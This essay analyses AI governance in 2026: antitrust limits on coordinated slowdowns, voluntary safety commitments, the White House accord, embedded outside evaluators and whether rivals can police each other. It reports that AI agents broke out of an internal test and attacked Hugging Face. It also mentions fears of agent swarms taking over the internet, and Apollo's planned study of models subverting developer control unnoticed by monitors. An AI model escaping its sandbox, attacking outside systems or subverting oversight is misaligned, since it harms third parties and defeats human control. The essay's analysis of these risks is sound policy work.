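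Anthropic's record is some evidence against that charge. Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allowed. Anthropic was much smaller then and had less to gain from preserving the leading companies' positions. But it was asking for guidance, and by 2026 it wanted a waiver. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported in October that AI companies had sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes much further than a narrow waiver for conversations.

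David Sacks dismissed the need for government help, telling the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". An agreement among them would be the conduct most likely to break Section 1, and if he meant only that each company should decide alone, the cautious ones would fall behind the rest.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts. The most common answer was that companies need official guidance but not an exemption. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors. Another warned that if agencies accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, they would soon hear the same argument for every other social goal.

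Guidance would be enough for threat sharing and testing, but it would be a weak basis for a joint pause because any customer could still sue. Companies that want to pause together need an Act of Congress, and the risk of a cartel is a good reason for that Act to let someone other than the companies decide when a pause starts and ends.

### How European law differs

European Union law gives such agreements a clearer defence. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave real competition in the market. In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient models.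 The Commission counted the environmental benefits to society as well as buyers' savings on electricity. An agreement among AI developers not to release AI models below a safety standard would closely resemble that deal.

A joint delay in training would still be hard to defend, because it could hold back the technical progress the exemption is meant to reward. The EU's special exemption for joint research generally excludes limits on output, as the American act does. Companies also have to judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions, and they risk heavy fines if they are wrong. Some safety measures need no agreement, because the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks.

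## Joint safety commitments and whether rivals can police each other

Rival developers can lawfully make many safety promises together, but each of them may later find it profitable to break one. A company that cares only about money will keep a promise as long as

G < q × L

G is what the company would gain by breaking the promise, q is the chance that it gets caught, and L is what it would then lose through fines, departing customers and staff, or harsher laws. Suppose that skipping a month of safety tests would let the company release a model before its rival and earn an extra $500 million. If getting caught would cost $2 billion, the company will run the tests only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 25%. If getting caught would cost less than $500 million, it will skip the tests even if it is sure to be caught.

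A company gets caught only if somebody finds out what it did and enough people agree that it broke its word. A vague promise therefore has a low q even when everyone can see the company's conduct. G grows when a rival is about to release a better model, so a promise that was easy to make can become hard to keep. Some executives would keep a promise at a loss because they believe in it, but rivals deciding whether to rely on them can't see their beliefs.

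### Promises made before 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including to have outsiders test their models before release, protect the weights of unreleased models, and report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the next year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on public evidence of what they had done. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

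These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. A company that guards its weights well has good reason not to explain how. But rivals have only the same public evidence for judging whether others are keeping the promise.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, this time including xAI, went further. Each promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. Keeping this promise could cost a company a great deal of revenue, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them.

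The Hugging Face attack showed how much depends on that judgement. OpenAI's safety policy has a "critical" tier, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. At the end of July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several outside experts thought the attack might have reached that tier, but that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI paused some training that summer, so it may have done much of what the policy required without saying that the policy required it.

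Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, and they now also warn each other about distillation. The agreement needs almost no enforcement because a member gains little by keeping such warnings to itself. The Forum doesn't inspect or fine its members, and nothing in its record suggests that it could make them keep a promise that would lose them customers.

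The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary too, but following it is one way for developers to meet their legal duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. It still has to meet its duties under the Act in some other way.

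The Act allows fines on these developers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so it could be fined about $6 billion, and an 8% or 9% chance of that fine would outweigh a $500 million gain. California's SB 53 penalizes large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, but its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is too small to deter a company with $500 million at stake, so deterrence under that law depends almost entirely on the company's concern for its reputation.

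### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some safety policies include conditions under which the company may relax them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also revised in 2025, is looser, since Google's adoption of its measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

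Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar escape clause. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy goes further, separating what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed, objects that this version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz set out Calvin's complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered by listing costly choices, including delaying Anthropic's Mythos model, aggressively filtering out biological information, and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

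A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if a rival has already released a dangerous model, one more company's restraint prevents less harm and loses it more customers. But the company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether its rival's are comparable, and it can't see most of them. Two companies could each lower their standards because they mistakenly believed the other had done so first. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment helps because it gives the accused rival a chance to correct the record.

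### The call to slow down

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the development of automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to slow down and were not calling for a pause.

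The signatories wrote that competition was too intense for any one laboratory to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma. As an invented example, suppose that two developers would each be $1 billion better off if both slowed down than if both raced. If only one slowed down, it would be $3 billion worse off than if both raced, and the other would be $3 billion better off. Each then does better by racing, whatever the other does. If they promised each other to slow down, each could gain $2 billion by cheating while the other kept its promise. With a 50% chance of detection, the promise would hold only if getting caught cost more than $4 billion.

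Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, starts with detection. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets that had nothing to do with their task. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that:

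- every frontier developer should give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way;
- democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal, which Amodei called the key to verifying the others. It also requires the least sacrifice of the three, because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down.

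His rivals replied warmly but committed to different things. Altman said that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Musk wrote that "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that followed Musk's suggestion would delay its income but keep its lead in research, and AI could go on building its successors in private, which was the first of Amodei's two worries.

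The Indian Express reported that Nadella backed the evaluators and announced a code of conduct for Microsoft's own models, but warned that a handful of companies must not control the process. Microsoft also sells other developers' models, so rules that left it dependent on two or three suppliers would hurt it.

Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that developers already have strong reasons to make their systems safe. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that anyone else do the same. The delay is a fair example of restraint without an agreement. But it doesn't address the signatories' worry about dangers that fall mostly on people who aren't the company's customers, which a developer has less reason to prevent.

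### The accord of 29 September

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI. Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, did not sign either, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

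Under the accord, each company should have four layers of control. The company should monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

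There is no penalty for breaking these commitments. The document has no legal weight, as Eastland noted in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, and it names no common auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The outside evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because each company decides what it intends, a weak control that worked as designed would pass. None of the four layers requires a company to slow down or hold back a model.

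Several signatories had little to change. OpenAI already had a safety committee that Kolter chairs, and Anthropic had already promised to admit evaluators. At SpaceX, Musk's shares let him elect most of the board, so it's hard to see how a committee of its directors could be meaningfully independent of him.

Even so, the accord changed the government's position. Trump had dismissed fears of AI as a "hoax", and his adviser David Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Now the president had endorsed such assessments, and under the text the measures might one day become law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start". Sacks treated it as final, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Each interpretation suited the man who gave it, since Anthropic wanted a federal law that would bind its rivals and Sacks had opposed one.

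### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over publication, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

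Anthropic replied that this account didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed, and a week later it announced terms for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

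| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with six staff; others have less access | Apollo Research (six staff), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | What each assessment needs, which can include unreleased models, source code and training data |
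| Talking to staff | METR had asked for private interviews | Unapproved staff can talk in substance only after the assessor tells OpenAI, under Apollo's terms |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The details come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

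OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Assessors who could speak only to approved staff would not have access much like an employee's. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

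Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations. He thought the programme plausibly met the accord but did not meet Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement left out. Anyone could compare the promise with the result, so q in the condition was close to 1. OpenAI lost a few days of good publicity.

Its programme is still substantial. Apollo will examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' control, whether subversion happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. Apollo also won the right to explain publicly the limits on its work. Otherwise, readers of a reassuring report couldn't tell whether Apollo had found no problem or had not been allowed to look.

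On 5 November, METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator captured by Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead.

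Dave Karpf made the main argument against the arrangement before either programme began. He wrote that banking supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that force, he argued, the arrangement will look more like the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the energy company's fraud. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also expects poorly paid evaluators to end up applying for jobs with the companies they inspect.

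OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rules include cooling-off periods, which may help with the second problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Hugging Face, which has been in talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, may not fully meet the aim of that standard. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and it bought Anthropic shares at the time of Anthropic's listing. If Anthropic chose Hugging Face and the acquisition went ahead, a shareholder and supplier of Anthropic would own one of its evaluators.

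### What a delay by one company is worth

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Smaller research runs would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research.

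Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay itself. The effect is presumably so small largely because other developers keep training as before. The estimate rests on a model of future progress that nobody can yet check. It also counts only when dangerous capabilities arrive, whereas six weeks of security work might make Anthropic's own model safer whenever it is finished.

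The delay is evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because the company made a sacrifice that its competitors did not. It is much weaker evidence that one company can slow the industry.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's responsible practices spread to others. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few of these conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

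Some of the record supports him. Altman promised to match Anthropic's evaluators within a day, and OpenAI's staff had already caused trouble for the company over Brockman's election spending. But as Mowshowitz observed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a recruit who wants to please a new employer may exaggerate how much the practice mattered. A bigger problem is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to attract those recruits. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, so Anthropic's way of making its rivals more careful also pushes them to move faster.

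### Can rivals catch each other?

When he announced the accord, Trump predicted that the companies would "be policing each other" because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He was assuming that rivals would notice a broken promise and that the company responsible would suffer.

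Rivals can examine a model once it's on sale. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 reasoning model behaved as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that, in one test of factual accuracy, Claude refused up to 70% of questions when it was unsure, whereas o3 answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company made a concession by letting a competitor publish unflattering findings about it.

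But these tests measured how finished models behave. Neither company could check whether the other had protected its weights, listened to its safety staff or followed its own policy during training, and those were the promises that mattered most in 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of an internal test, and the more capable of the two models behind them was unreleased, so Anthropic could not have discovered the attack by testing OpenAI's public products.

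Rivals played no visible part in uncovering these failures. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. On the day Trump announced the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the attacks. Anthropic and Meta each disclosed their own incidents. Companies that share a failure have little reason to accuse each other of it.

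Employees know much more than competitors, so their freedom to speak has a large effect on q. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was the job. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

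Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared, and a company can have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may say to an evaluator will probably say less. OpenAI could fix much of this problem with a precise written rule and private interviews, which METR proposed to developers the following week. The approval list that OpenAI adopted in November makes the problem worse, because it lets the company identify unapproved employees who have come forward.

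Trump's other assumption, that a company suffers badly when something goes wrong, also only partly fits the Hugging Face case. OpenAI paused training, faced subpoenas and a lawsuit from California, and postponed its stock-market listing until, Altman said, it could make confident decisions about safety. Yet in late September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in May. Investors seem to have cared more about what the models could do than about the incident. Governments caused the company's heaviest losses, rather than competitors winning its customers.

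The Federal Trade Commission could add to those losses. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers about things that matter to them, which can include safety. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under President Biden, has argued that it could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

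The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It first obtains an order, then can impose large penalties if the company violates it. In 2012 Facebook settled a case over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the settlement. The new order also required an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board, designated compliance officers and an outside assessor. These resemble the layers in the White House accord, except that Facebook can be punished for neglecting them.

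This power works best against precise statements. A company that says it tested a model for 30 days but tested it for only three has plainly deceived people. A company that promises "robust" controls has said little that anyone could prove false. One that announces a weaker policy before following it hasn't deceived anybody. Enforcement can therefore make companies promise less. Calvin complains that Anthropic did this when it wrote, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on the models it uses internally.

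### A first step, or a rule for the willing

Supporters of voluntary commitments have a strong argument about speed. Congress had passed no frontier safety law by early December 2026, while evaluators were already working in two companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that companies should set standards in parallel with legislation because laws take time and AI development continues in the meantime. Companies can also test arrangements that legislators wouldn't know how to write. METR, Apollo and the two developers are learning which secrets evaluators need and which redactions they can accept, and a later law could use what they learn. SB 53 similarly drew on practices that several developers already followed.

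Climate reporting followed this path over a longer period. Companies first published emissions figures in whatever form they liked, then a common voluntary framework appeared in 2017, and governments later made much of it compulsory. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) place AI at the start of the same path. They searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Almost none of the companies acknowledged the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, although experts ranked it among the most severe risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% mentioned discrimination and 15% mentioned misalignment. The sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic because neither was publicly listed at the time.

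The same history also supports the case for mandatory reporting. When Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% compared with similar European firms, according to a 2021 study that Saeri and colleagues cite. The requirement changed what companies did even though many had already been publishing figures for years.

Voluntary rules also cover only the companies that join them. Meta stayed out of the EU code, Microsoft didn't sign the accord, and no Chinese developer was asked to. This problem is worst for a pause, since every company that stays out raises G for those that joined, while a standard for outside testing can do some good even if only half the industry adopts it. Evidence from 2026 suggests that companies will accept evaluators, audits and information-sharing without a law, but will negotiate hard over anything that reveals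 secrets or slows them down.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have promised the most, have both suggested that voluntary commitments are not enough on their own. OpenAI has made that argument, The Indian Express reported. In a November essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for a law that would require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer and set speed limits on AI that builds its own successors.
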